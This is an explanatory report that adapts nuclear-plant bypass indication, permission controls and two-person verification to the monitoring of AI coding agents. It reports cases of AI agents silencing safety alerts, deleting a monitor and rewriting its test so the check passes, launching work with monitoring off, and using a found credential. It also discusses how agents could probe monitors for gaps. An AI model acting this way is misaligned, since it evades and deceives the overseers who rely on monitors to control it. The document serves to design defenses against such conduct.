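Schwencer (1984), in *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, applied the guide to the design of River Bend, a plant in Louisiana. Schwencer headed an NRC licensing branch and was writing to the company responsible for the plant. The plant's control room had an alarm tile for each safety system and a grid of smaller lights beneath it to show which part was out. But the tiles did not reflect the loss of supporting systems. If staff bypassed one train of the standby cooling water, the tiles for the diesel generator and emergency pumps that needed this water stayed dark, and operators had to work out the connection themselves.

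The company argued that the plant's ordinary water supply might still cool the equipment. The NRC accepted this, but the plant's accident analysis did not rely on the ordinary supply, so operators could not count on it in an emergency. Schwencer agreed that the display could distinguish a system that cannot work from a "degraded" one that works only with such help. The control room had to show both conditions continuously.

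River Bend had some spare lights, and the company proposed that operators switch them on by hand whenever a supporting system went out of service. Schwencer objected to the manual step. Researchers for the NRC had judged that updating status boards by hand was very important to safety and very prone to error.

Some manual entry is unavoidable because many valves and other parts have no sensors. Where automatic indication is impractical, the NRC lets operators turn on the tile themselves, and staff may also have to test the equipment before returning it to service. However, NRC guidance for reviewers discourages letting operators cancel even a false bypass light, unless the designers show that no other practical design would prevent the false indication. Under these rules, a forgetful operator may leave a working train marked as out, which is inconvenient, but cannot easily hide an outage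 that a sensor has detected.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC also added a regulation, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(v), that requires automatic indication of whether safety systems are bypassed or operable. It covers construction applications that were pending in early 1982, as well as later designs, so it did not by itself change plants that were already running.

### Evidence for the displays

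*Safety system status monitoring*, a summary of research at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, reports shortcomings in the displays and procedures that operators were using, including some that plants had installed specifically to meet the regulator's guidelines. The full study, NUREG/CR-3621, found that written procedures reduced memory errors but not every kind of error. Existing displays helped operators, but none made errors less likely in every monitoring task.

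The laboratory proposed 12 criteria for a better system, and Schwencer attached them to the letter. One is that the display should emphasise what a bypass does to the safety system rather than to the supporting equipment. Another is that an operator should be able to name a component and find out what would stop working without it. The criteria also include updating the display promptly, especially for equipment without sensors, and leaving out anything the operator doesn't need.

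Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often plants lost track of outages before and after installing automatic displays. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no technical or regulatory problems with the guide in 2015, but it examined whether the text needed revising, not whether the displays had prevented anything. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the five cases of steam-driven pumps in the early 1980s. The one working indicator led an operator to the fault within about an hour, while one of the other pumps was apparently out of service for eight days.

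### Time limits on outages

An American plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how long a train may be out of service while the reactor is running. A common limit for one of two trains is 72 hours. If staff cannot restore the train in time, they must shut the reactor down. If both trains are out of service, they often have one hour to begin the shutdown.

For some equipment, staff must also check the backup that is still in service. When an emergency diesel generator is out, staff have 24 hours under the NRC's standard specifications to confirm that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or to start it and show that it works.

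A rough calculation shows why a company with two AI monitors would want to test one before bypassing the other, and to limit how long the bypass lasts. Suppose each monitor has one unnoticed, week-long outage a year. An engineer who bypasses one monitor without checking the other has about a 2% chance of leaving the agent unwatched immediately. If the engineer first tests the other monitor and it works, it could still fail during the bypass. The chance of that is about 0.1% for an eight-hour bypass and about 2% for a week-long one.

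The time limit has to run from when the outage began, or at least from the last successful test. At Salem, operators counted the loss of their alarm panel from when they discovered it, which left out the previous 90 minutes. In an AI company, a log alert that last passed a test in April may have been out since then, even if somebody noticed only this morning.

Outages can create risks even when the rules permit them. The NRC has described plants where the rules let staff put one instrument channel into its "tripped" state, after which a single failure in another channel could stop safety systems from working properly. The danger came from the combination, which the limits on individual channels didn't address. A company that allows one monitor to be out for eight hours should also work out what happens if a data feed or another monitor fails during that time.

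Shutting down is not always the safest response. A reactor needs feedwater while it cools, so if all the emergency feedwater trains are out of service, the standard specifications for many plants suspend the requirement to shut down until staff restore one. Similarly, an AI agent that stops abruptly while moving a database may leave it unusable. The company can define a safe stopping point in advance, such as the end of the current transaction, and revoke the agent's access then.

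Chemical plants and refineries follow a comparable standard, IEC 61511, for their automatic safety systems. A plant may keep running with part of such a system bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. Staff must get authorisation for each bypass and log it, and operators must be able to see which bypasses are active. The permitted time depends on the plant's own analysis, unlike the fixed 72-hour limit in a reactor licence. AI companies would probably also have to start by basing limits on their own analyses, because nobody has the outage records to justify a common limit.

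### A display for three AI components

The overnight coding agent had an action classifier, a reasoning monitor and a log alert. In the unlucky week described at the start, the log alert had reached nobody since a paging account expired in the spring, and on Tuesday an engineer switched off the classifier. On Thursday a colleague wants to stop the reasoning monitor for an hour. Suppose that the company is also running a second copy of the agent, to which nobody has attached a reasoning monitor. A useful display on Thursday morning might look like this:

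| | Action classifier | Reasoning monitor | Log alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last heartbeat | Tuesday, 14:05 | 10 seconds ago | 10 seconds ago |
| Last test event detected end to end | Tuesday, 09:00 | Today, 09:00 | 14 April |
| Agents covered | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Alert recipients | None needed, because it blocks commands | Engineer on call | Nobody |
| Model version in use | None | Same as the tested version | No model, only fixed rules |
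| Current bypass | Switched off after false blocks | None | None |
| Owner of the bypass | The engineer who switched it off | | |
| Expiry of the bypass | Tuesday, 18:00 (overdue) | | |
| State | Bypassed | Degraded | Out |

The log alert covers both agents, but it has not passed a full test since April, and nobody receives its alerts. It still appears healthy if judged only by its heartbeat, the regular signal a program sends to show that it is running.

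The colleague can see that the reasoning monitor is the only component still working. The display also shows that if the second copy of the agent takes a key from the billing department, no component will block it or alert anyone. That copy is already in joint loss, so the company should pause it whether or not the repair goes ahead.

The display could start with a line for each kind of failure, to make gaps in oversight easier to see. For stolen keys, the original agent has one working component out of three, and the second copy has none. For weakened tests, only the reasoning monitor protects against the failure, so stopping it for an hour would leave both copies without that oversight. The company could pause both copies for the hour or take away their permission to change tests.

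Each component needs a different end-to-end test. The classifier should block a harmless command made to look dangerous. The reasoning monitor should react to a test agent whose reasoning contains a planted remark about borrowing a key. For the log alert, the company can put a dummy key in the logs, but the test should pass only when the engineer on call acknowledges the page. The expired paging account went unnoticed from spring until autumn, and a daily test would have exposed it within a day.

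The display has to get the number of agents from a source other than the monitors. An agent that starts without a monitor won't appear on any list the monitors produce, so the display would show full coverage. The service that handles requests to the model is a better source, since every agent has to use it. The choice of source matters at OpenAI, where agents launched software with monitoring switched off in several cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

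The three components would have River Bend's cooling water problem if they shared one data feed. When the feed stops, the display should mark all three as out, not just the feed. Layers of monitoring can also depend on one another. Business Today describes OpenAI's expanded system as probes of the model's internal activity, followed by reviewer models and then investigative agents. If a later layer looks only at cases that an earlier one has picked out, it cannot serve as a backup when the earlier one is out.

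Engineers should be able to manually mark a component as out, for example when a human reviewer is ill. Only a passed test, not a restart, should mark it as working again. At the Maine Yankee nuclear plant in March 1993, a technician tried to clear trouble indications by rebooting a control processor. The next day, a plant engineer found that a backup system for shutting down the reactor had been inoperable since the reboot.

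### Why a heartbeat would miss silenced alerts

When an OpenAI agent silenced safety alerts on 3 October 2026, the monitor kept running, so its heartbeat would have stayed normal. A test that planted a finding and checked only that it reached the database would also have passed, because the monitor was still saving its results. The number of alert recipients, however, would have fallen to zero. The Korea Times reports that the alerts were meant for OpenAI's security team, so a test that required that team's acknowledgement would have failed.

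The monitor deleted on 6 October would have stopped sending a heartbeat, but a display would show the missing heartbeat only if it still listed that monitor. If the display takes its list of monitors from the program's own settings, deleting the settings also deletes the monitor's row. The subagent had also replaced the automated test with one that passed only if the monitor was absent. OpenAI would therefore need to keep the list of required monitors and the test events where the agent cannot edit them.

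Displaying the model version can reveal a model replacement that heartbeats and easy test events may miss. When an older model replaced one of the judges in Yang's experiment, a heartbeat would have stayed normal, and the older model would probably have passed an easy test event.

### Terminating workloads that lack a safety case

A status display depends on somebody reading it and acting. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a rule that software would enforce. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload. A safety case is a written, evidence-backed argument that something is safe enough for a particular use. Under the plan, software would terminate any workload without a valid case. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, it would also terminate workloads that have a case but do not meet its specifications.

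OpenAI has also written initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. According to *Safety Systems*, an index of OpenAI's research, they cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The monitoring cases could follow a similar outline, but their value will depend on what the software checks when a workload runs.

If the software checked only that somebody had approved a case, it would miss most of the failures in the example. A case approved in September is no evidence that the classifier is on today, so the software would have to compare the case with live information like that in the table. For example, the case might require a reasoning monitor that has passed a test in the past day and can page at least one person. By silencing the alerts on 3 October, the agent would have broken the second condition, and the software would have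 stopped the workload even though the monitor's heartbeat was still normal.

If an approved case covers a category such as routine evaluations, an agent might be able to launch something dangerous by labelling it as one. The category should therefore depend on facts the agent does not control, such as which model the workload uses and whether it can reach the internet.

A rule for every category could also change how OpenAI treats weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, which it had exempted from misalignment monitoring. Someone would have to justify that exemption in writing, and the software could check that any workload run under the exemption uses such a model.

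### The cost in lost work

OpenAI has given no figure for how much work the rule would stop. Its slowdown in August gives some idea of what a large interruption involves. TechSpot reports that OpenAI paused research workloads in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and that some later resumed under tighter controls. Because that pause was broad and deliberate, it is weak evidence of how often an automatic rule would stop a workload once most workloads had valid cases.

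In the probability example, each of the two monitors is out for 2% of the year, and shared causes account for 10% of those outages. If the company stops the agent whenever either monitor is out, it loses about 330 hours of work a year. If it stops the agent only when both are out, it loses about 20 hours, but the agent runs with a single monitor for the other 310 hours. A rule between these two would limit how long the agent can run with one monitor. For instance, the company could allow up to eight hours, provided the remaining monitor has just passed a test.

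Monitoring every workload also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring would take 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so it would use about a sixth of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* instead describes the 20% as a fifth of a computing cluster.

Pausing a workload can lose much less work than terminating it, because a paused workload can later continue from where it stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small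 set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses to be low severity.

That arrangement works when a monitor is running and may have raised a false alarm. It works less well when the monitor is missing, because the user would have no findings to examine and would often be the person most eager to finish the job. A company could instead pause a workload when its oversight disappears, let it resume once a test shows that the oversight is back, and terminate it if that doesn't happen within a set time.

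Failing closed also lets an intruder stop the company's work by breaking a monitor. For most companies this is better than an unwatched agent, because people notice stopped work quickly. The greater risk is probably that frequent false stops lead staff to ask for permanent exemptions. The company should treat each exemption like any other bypass, with an owner and an expiry date.

### When the display itself fails

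Salem's alarm panel looked normal for 90 minutes after it had stopped updating, and a status display for AI monitors could freeze in the same way. Every entry should therefore show when it was last updated and change to "unknown" if that was too long ago. The company can also take a harmless test component out of service and check that the display shows the outage. An "unknown" component should count as out of service, although a broken display could then pause a lot of work.

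The status display should share few dependencies with the monitors it reports on. The NRC describes a plant where three instrument channels had only two power sources. If one source failed, staff could not bypass the resulting safety signal, because the bypass circuit used the same power. Similarly, a display that runs in the same cloud account as the monitors could fail with them, when engineers need it most. The display should also have read-only access to the monitors' status. If people could use it to switch monitors off, it would be one more shared control that could disable them all.

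Engineers also have to practise working without the status display. Digital control systems are generally reliable, but their failure could affect operators' performance and so the safety of the plant, according to research for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Engineers who come to trust a green light may also stop asking colleagues the kind of question that exposed the bypassed coolers at Three Mile Island in 1993. For planned bypasses, testing the partner component directly protects against this, because the result doesn't depend on the display.

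### Tired readers

A company with 500 workloads and three components on each would have 1,500 states to display. Nobody will read them all, and the crew at Three Mile Island overlooked an important light among dozens. The main view should therefore list only the workloads that have lost a component, starting with those that have the fewest components left to cover a given kind of failure. The other workloads can be one click away.

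Test events add to the burden if each one pages a person. The company can have most of them stop automatically at the paging service, and ask an engineer to acknowledge one perhaps once per shift. It would then detect a broken monitor within minutes, but might not notice an absent engineer until the next shift.

Expiry dates on bypasses also help, because people stop noticing a warning that stays lit for months, as happened with the yellow maintenance tags in some control rooms. When a bypass expires, its owner should have to restore the component or request an extension from someone who can see which other components are disabled. If owners can extend their own bypasses with one click, they will probably do so out of habit.

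### Agents that can read the display

An accurate list of missing safeguards would be very useful to an agent willing to wait for a gap in oversight. Models sometimes reason about how a task will be monitored or rewarded, and OpenAI has studied the internal processes behind that reasoning.

The company should keep agents from reading the display, but this only partly solves the problem. Agents increasingly do the engineering work that people need the display for. If an agent asks to stop one monitor for a repair and the software refuses because its partner is out, the refusal reveals the partner's state. The company could send such requests to a person and give the agent no reason for the answer. An agent can also test a classifier by trying a slightly forbidden command and seeing whether anything blocks it. An outage of an asynchronous monitor would be harder for the agent to detect, since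 such a monitor normally gives no immediate response.

Engineers should still be able to see the display, because in most of the known cases people left safeguards out for lack of information, and no agent is known to have waited for a gap. Failing closed, which means pausing an agent whenever too few of its monitors are working, also leaves the agent little to gain from knowing about an outage, unless it can act before the pause takes effect. The delay between a monitor's failure and the pause therefore needs to be short, particularly for agents that can delete data or use powerful credentials.

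## Permission controls

Permission controls determine which people, programs and AI agents may switch a component off. The computer blocks anyone else who tries, even if that person forgot to check the status display.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

The main ideas behind permission controls date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for controlling who may use or change stored information.

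Under the principle of least privilege, every user and program has only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the list of programs investigators have to check when somebody misuses a permission. The overnight coding agent has to edit project files and run tests, but it does not need to change the log alert's rules, so it should not have permission to, however well it has behaved.

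Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys. For a safe-deposit box, the customer holds one key and the bank holds the other. When different people or programs hold the keys, one accident or one dishonest person is not enough to open the lock.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default and listing what is allowed. If a company forgets to list something harmless that the agent needs, the agent gets stuck and somebody complains. With a list of what is forbidden, nothing visible happens when the company forgets something dangerous. For example, it might forbid the agent from switching off the log alert but forget to forbid it from editing the list of people the alert pages.

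A list of who can use an off switch is also incomplete by itself. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he could change the list of people with access, and whether he could change who may change that list. Similarly, anyone who could give themselves permission to use the classifier's off switch effectively has access to it.

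### Separation of duty

Separation of duty comes from bookkeeping. One employee orders goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the bill, so a dishonest buyer needs a colleague's help to make the company pay for goods that never arrived. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial computer systems needed rules of this kind more than the secrecy rules the military had developed. In their model, people change important data only through approved programs, and whoever approves a program may not run it.

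A static rule limits which roles a person may hold, while a dynamic rule limits who may act on a particular request, depending on what has already happened to it. Suppose a company has four engineers and wants one person to request each bypass and another to approve it. Under a static rule, two engineers may only request and the other two may only approve, which allows four combinations of requester and approver. Under a dynamic rule, all four may do either, but never both for the same request, which allows twelve combinations. Work is therefore less likely to be delayed when an engineer is ill. But the software has to record who made each request to enforce a dynamic rule, whereas anyone can check a static rule by reading the list of roles.

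Nash and Poland describe a dynamic rule from real commerce that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers could not enforce by themselves, though they say the rule can be implemented efficiently. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly but met neither the Defense Department's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules, so a standard can be a poor guide to whether a particular design works.

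A company with redundant monitors needs both static and dynamic rules. A static rule can prevent one person from administering two monitors that back each other up. But whether anyone should switch off the classifier at a given time depends on whether the other monitors are working then. A list of roles doesn't contain that information, so a dynamic rule, such as a bypass lock, has to check it.

### Permissions for the coding agent

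For the overnight coding agent, the permissions might look like this:

| | What the agent can do | Who can make changes |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Read and edit | The agent and the engineers |
| Classifier settings | Nothing | Platform administrator |
| Reasoning monitor settings and alert recipients | Nothing | Safety administrator |
| Log alert rules and recipients | Nothing | Security administrator |
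| Stored logs | Add entries through the logging service | Nobody, until the storage period ends |

If no other account can reset the administrators' passwords, someone would need three credentials to disable all three components, so the cover number is 3.

The table only works if the agent has its own identity. An agent that runs under an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can, and the logs will show the engineer's name whichever of them acted. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that Jim Sherlock, a vice president at the cybersecurity company ProCircular, favours giving each agent a separate identity, with permissions only for its task. Subagents also need their own identities and limited permissions. If the OpenAI subagent that silenced safety alerts on 3 October had lacked permission to change the recipients, it could not have carried out its parent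 agent's order.

Credentials should expire quickly, and agents should not share them. In the running example, the agent probably could not have used the billing department's key it found if that key had expired an hour after the department last needed it. Sherlock recommends time-limited credentials, which cloud services already offer. When agents don't share keys, investigators can also tell which agent acted.

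He also suggests routing agents' tool requests through a gateway, where software can look for sudden bursts of requests, unusually large data transfers or repeated refusals. An agent that keeps being refused access to the monitor's settings is worth investigating even if it never gets in. The US government's October guidance on control incidents also recommends a monitored gateway for any network access that agents need, according to The Vanguard USA. However, a gateway can become a shared dependency if all the monitors get their data from it.

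A company first has to know which agents it has. Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should inventory their agents and divide them into small groups, so that they can restrict or revoke each group's access with the cloud platform's existing controls. He and Sherlock work for companies that sell security services, and they present their advice as coming from experience, without test results.

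Under the US guidance, operators should test controls, including with simulated attacks, before using them. For permissions, a tester can log in as the agent and try to change every item in the table that the agent should not be able to change. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that ordinary use will not reveal a missing restriction, because ordinary users rarely attempt actions that should be blocked.

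### Code that contains its own monitor

Permissions work less well when the monitor is part of the program the agent has to edit, because a file permission allows or blocks changes regardless of whether they improve the file or remove the monitor.

Moving the monitor into a separate, protected file does not solve this. The program still has to send its activity to the monitor, and the agent can delete the line that does so. An automated test could detect the missing line, but an agent that can edit the test can reverse it. On 6 October, the GPT-6 Astra subagent deleted the line and reversed the test. Clark and Wilson's model has a related weakness, because it depends on the approved programs remaining correct, which is hard to ensure when engineers or agents keep changing them.

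The alternative is to enforce oversight at a point that the program depends on but the agent cannot edit. A program that uses a language model has to request output from an inference engine, the software that runs the model. If the engine rejects the request, the program gets no output, whatever its own code contains.

OpenAI built a system of this kind for its research and announced it in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks research jobs and can stop their model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the company put the control in the inference engines because every request must pass through a small number of uniform paths there. The code of research jobs is a bad place for a critical safeguard because many teams own it and change it often.

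ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the process. A research job registers with Control Room, specifies its approved safety case and receives an ID, which it attaches to every request for model output. Before answering each request, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped. The job's code keeps running and can keep sending requests, but the engine refuses them.

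The 35-second delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted computers to check every access afresh and advised scepticism towards any design that gains speed by remembering the results of earlier checks. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Even with the delay, Control Room would probably have helped a lot in September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically after the alert, and that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. But confusion about whether the run should have been stopped took up part of that time, and Control Room does not prevent such confusion. The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop a run, and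 OpenAI still allows its teams 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

Stopping a model's output also does not stop processes the model has already started. If the agent has started a script that deletes old files, the script will keep deleting them after the engine cuts the agent off. To stop the script, the company also has to revoke the credentials it uses. The engine must check that an ID belongs to the job that presents it, or a stopped job could continue by using another job's ID.

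The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that Control Room fails closed: if a fault or an attack takes the service down, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. When OpenAI announced the system, this already applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room, because the system cannot block an engine that doesn't request permission.

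No outsider has confirmed how well this works. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published independent test results or disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### Automatic blocking of attempts to disable monitors

After the October cases, OpenAI also changed Auto-Review, the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. OpenAI already required its staff to use Auto-Review with the coding agent Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI saying that the reviewer now has specific instructions on misalignment monitoring and can detect and block attempts to disable that monitoring.

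The earlier, general instruction was apparently not enough. Neither of the October runs stopped automatically, and if both agents were working in Codex, the reviewer should have been checking them. It may not have recognised the deletion of a monitor during a routine migration as an attack on security. Naming monitors explicitly could help the reviewer recognise such deletions. OpenAI has published no figures on how many attempts the new version catches. In a statement in The Straits Times, it said only that it is making monitoring harder for models to disable.

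Auto-Review relies on judgement, so it can make mistakes that a permission rule cannot. If OpenAI's reviewer had the same 17% miss rate as Anthropic's classifier, and an agent could try three times before the software stopped it, at least one attempt would get through about 43% of the time. This estimate assumes that the attempts are independent, which is pessimistic because a reviewer that catches one attempt will probably catch a similar one. A rule that denies the agent access to the alert recipients remains equally reliable however many times the agent tries.

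But unlike a file permission, a reviewer can read a change to a program and notice that it removes the monitor. To do this, the reviewer has to receive edits as well as commands. Anthropic's classifier skips edits inside the project folder, so it could have missed a deletion like Astra's.

A reviewer that blocks every change to monitoring code would also block ordinary repairs, like the one the researcher asked for on 3 October. Engineers and agents therefore need an approved way to take a monitor out of service, or they will look for an unapproved one.

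### Tests of permission rules for agents

Researchers have tested permission rules for agents mainly against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent reads. A common benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 realistic tasks, such as handling email or paying bills, with attacks hidden in some of the material.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without reading any untrusted material. Another model extracts information from emails and documents but cannot use tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against security rules. A rule might block sending a confidential file to an address that came from an unknown sender's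 email.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. The guarantees cover only what the rules forbid, and someone has to write and maintain those rules.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and leaves the agent unchanged. Developers write rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and software checks each tool call against these rules before it runs. In one set of tests on AgentDojo, the rules cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little loss of task success.

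These results are encouraging for rules that software enforces outside the model, but neither experiment tested whether an agent could disable its own monitor. The two designs would probably perform differently in a case like the one on 3 October. The agent misapplied an instruction from the researcher, whom CaMeL would treat as a trusted source, so tracking the instruction's origin would not have helped. A plain rule against changing the alert recipients, which either system could include, would have stopped the agent if it could reach the recipient list only through a controlled tool.

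Rules are also harder to write for coding agents than for agents that pay bills. Software can check a payment's recipient and amount, but a coding agent often works by running programs it has just written. Rules could reduce task success much more for coding agents.

### The bypass lock, step by step

A bypass lock keeps one record for each group of components that guard against the same kind of failure. A bypass goes through six steps:

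1. An engineer or agent requests a bypass and names the component, the reason and the time needed.
2. The lock reserves every group to which the component belongs, then tests the other components in those groups. If another bypass has already reserved a group, or any partner fails its test, the lock refuses and cancels its own reservations.
3. The lock issues a permit for that one component, with an expiry time and a serial number. The component switches off only if it receives both this permit and its own administrator's credential.
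4. When the work is done or the permit expires, whichever comes first, the component switches back on.
5. The lock sends a test event through the component and waits for the right response.
6. If the test passes, the lock releases the groups. If it fails, the groups stay reserved and the lock pauses the supervised agent.

While the bypass lasts, the lock keeps testing the partners and pauses the agent if one of them fails.

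Step 3 applies separation of privilege. The lock can issue permits but cannot use them, even if an intruder controls it, and an administrator cannot use the off switch without a permit. If the lock could switch components off by itself, an intruder who broke into it could disable them all at once.

Some failures can be detected by only one component, as when only the reasoning monitor can detect weakened tests. The lock should prevent that component from being disabled until the company has paused the agent or restricted its permissions.

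#### Two requests at the same time

Suppose that at 14:00 one engineer asks to bypass the classifier and another asks to bypass the log alert. If the lock tested each component's partner before making its reservation, both requests could succeed, because both components would still be working when the tests ran.

The lock prevents this by reserving the group before it tests anything. The database has to make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that only one request can succeed even if both arrive in the same millisecond. The other request fails, and that engineer can try again later.

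Two requests can also block each other when their components belong to several groups. One request might reserve the group for stolen keys while the other reserves the group for deleted data, so each still needs the group that the other holds. If the lock always reserves groups in the same order, both requests start with the same group and one of them gets through.

#### A crash while the lock is held

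When the time limit on a bypass lock runs out, the permit should end, but the reservation should remain until the classifier has passed its test. Locks in ordinary software often release automatically at the time limit so that a crashed program cannot block everyone else. If a bypass lock did the same and the engineer's repair program crashed while the classifier was off, a colleague could switch off the log alert as well.

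The lock can also crash. It should write each reservation to permanent storage before issuing a permit, so that it can find unfinished bypasses when it restarts. While it is down, nobody can start a new bypass, and existing permits still expire on schedule because each component checks the expiry time itself. If the stored records are lost, the lock should treat each group as reserved until all of that group's components have passed a test.

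A repair program might also freeze for two hours, then resume and send a command to switch off the classifier under an expired permit. The classifier should check the expiry time and reject the command. In case its clock is wrong, it should also reject any permit with a lower serial number than one it has already received.

#### The emergency override

Anyone on call should be able to pause an agent without going through the lock, because pausing does not reduce oversight. They can then handle most emergencies by pausing the agent instead of overriding the lock.

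Occasionally, pausing an agent is more dangerous than letting it continue. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a customer database when the classifier starts blocking every command, and the log alert has just failed. The lock prevents anyone from bypassing the classifier, but stopping would leave the database unusable. An override could allow the bypass for fifteen minutes, restrict the agent to the commands needed to finish the move, and page the security team immediately. Logging would continue, and extending the override would require a new decision. A second person should also approve the override if one is available in time.

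The company has to decide in advance who may use the override. OpenAI lets users resume a long-running session that a monitor has paused, but letting the same users switch the monitor off would be less reasonable. When an agent is part of purchased software, the supplier and the customer may each assume that the other can stop it. IT Brew raises this issue about the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them.

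### Migrating a monitored program

Suppose a company uses an AI model to answer customers' emails, in a program that contains a reasoning monitor. An action classifier and a log alert run outside the program. The company asks a coding agent to move the program to new code, using a reference program that has no monitor. The old version keeps running while the agent prepares the new one, so the company needs a bypass only during the switch, which should take about 20 minutes.

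| Time | Event | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An engineer requests a bypass of the reasoning monitor. The classifier passes its test, but nobody receives the log alert's page | Refuses |
| 10:40 | The engineer has renewed the expired paging account and asks again. Both partners pass | Reserves the group and issues a one-hour permit |
| 10:45 | The coding agent installs the new version, from which it has deleted the monitor | Keeps testing the partners |
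| 11:05 | The agent reports that the work is finished | Sends a test event |
| 11:06 | No alert arrives | Keeps the group reserved and cuts off the program's access to the model |
| 11:30 | The engineer restores the monitor, and a new test passes | Releases the group and restores access |

The lock revealed at 10:00 that the log alert had reached nobody since the spring, and at 11:06 that the monitor was missing, although the agent had reported success. Customers waited 24 minutes longer for answers. The test worked because the lock kept it outside the program, where the agent could not reverse it.

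The lock only works when someone requests a bypass, and Astra deleted the monitor without requesting one. The company therefore also needs a check at launch, so that the inference engine serves a new version only after its monitor has passed a test. OpenAI's rule on safety cases could include such a check.

### Roles that grow too broad

Least privilege is tedious to maintain. A company with 1,500 components has as many off switches, and nobody will write a separate rule for each one. The company will group permissions into roles instead, and each role will give its holders more power than most of their tasks require. Employees also often keep their old permissions when they change teams.

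Time-limited permits reduce this problem because an engineer's role then gives only the right to request a bypass, while the component's administrator keeps the broad permission to use an off switch. The company can also remove permissions that nobody has used for a few months, but it must exempt emergency permissions, which may be rarely used for good reason.

Some permissions do not appear in any role. METR and Redwood Research found two request settings at OpenAI that a review of everyone's roles would not have revealed, so the company also has to search the software for settings that can turn a monitor off.

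### Delays

The lock's tests might take a minute, but a human approval could easily take twenty. A team that needs ten approvals a week would spend more than three hours waiting, usually when something is already broken. Engineers under pressure may then share a credential or ask for a permanent exemption, and either would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles because people apply protection correctly only if it fits the way they work.

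A company can limit the delays by letting the lock automatically grant short bypasses when all the partners are working, and requiring human approval only for overrides and for components that have no partner. The risk of a short bypass with tested partners is low enough that human review would add little, and an approver who sees twenty routine requests a day may stop reading them.

### An administrator above the rules

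Someone can always change the permission rules. Most systems have what Saltzer and Schroeder call hierarchical control, in which each authorisation has another that governs who may change it. The chain has to end somewhere, often with a cloud account that can reset every password. The holder of that account could make themselves administrator of all three monitors and rewrite the lock to issue any permit they like. The cover number is therefore still 1 for the account holder or anyone who steals their credential.

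Failing closed does not help with this, because an intruder who took over Control Room could leave it running and keep approving a job that OpenAI had stopped.

The company can at least make the top administrator's power slow and conspicuous to use. It can keep the top credential out of daily work and make changes to the permission rules wait 24 hours before they take effect, with a notice to every monitor's administrator. Someone who steals the credential then has to go unnoticed for a day, while urgent repairs can still go through the override. The company should also keep a copy of the log in a separate account, preferably with another provider, where the top administrator cannot erase it. None of this works if the same person controls the waiting period, receives the notices and holds the other account, which is likely at a company with only one administrator.

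## Two-person verification

An administrator who controls every permission can get past a bypass lock, and an engineer who is allowed to restore a monitor can still restore it badly. A second person can help with both problems in different ways. The terms "two-person rule" and "double-check" cover three practices that prevent different problems.

### Authorising, watching and checking afterwards

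Under two-person authorisation, a lock or computer blocks an action until two people have agreed to it. In concurrent verification, the second person watches the first do the work, and both confirm that they have the right component before anything changes. In independent verification, the second person later determines from the evidence whether the result is right.

| Practice | Can stop | Cannot stop |
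|---|---|---|
| Two-person authorisation | A thief with one stolen credential, or an engineer with a poor reason for a bypass | A slip after both have agreed, such as switching off the log alert when the approval was for the classifier |
| Concurrent verification | That slip, before it takes effect | A misunderstanding that both people share |
| Independent verification | A monitor staying off because somebody forgot to switch it back on or restored it wrongly | Harm done before the check, such as the theft of data |

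None of the three stops two people who work together to disable a monitor.

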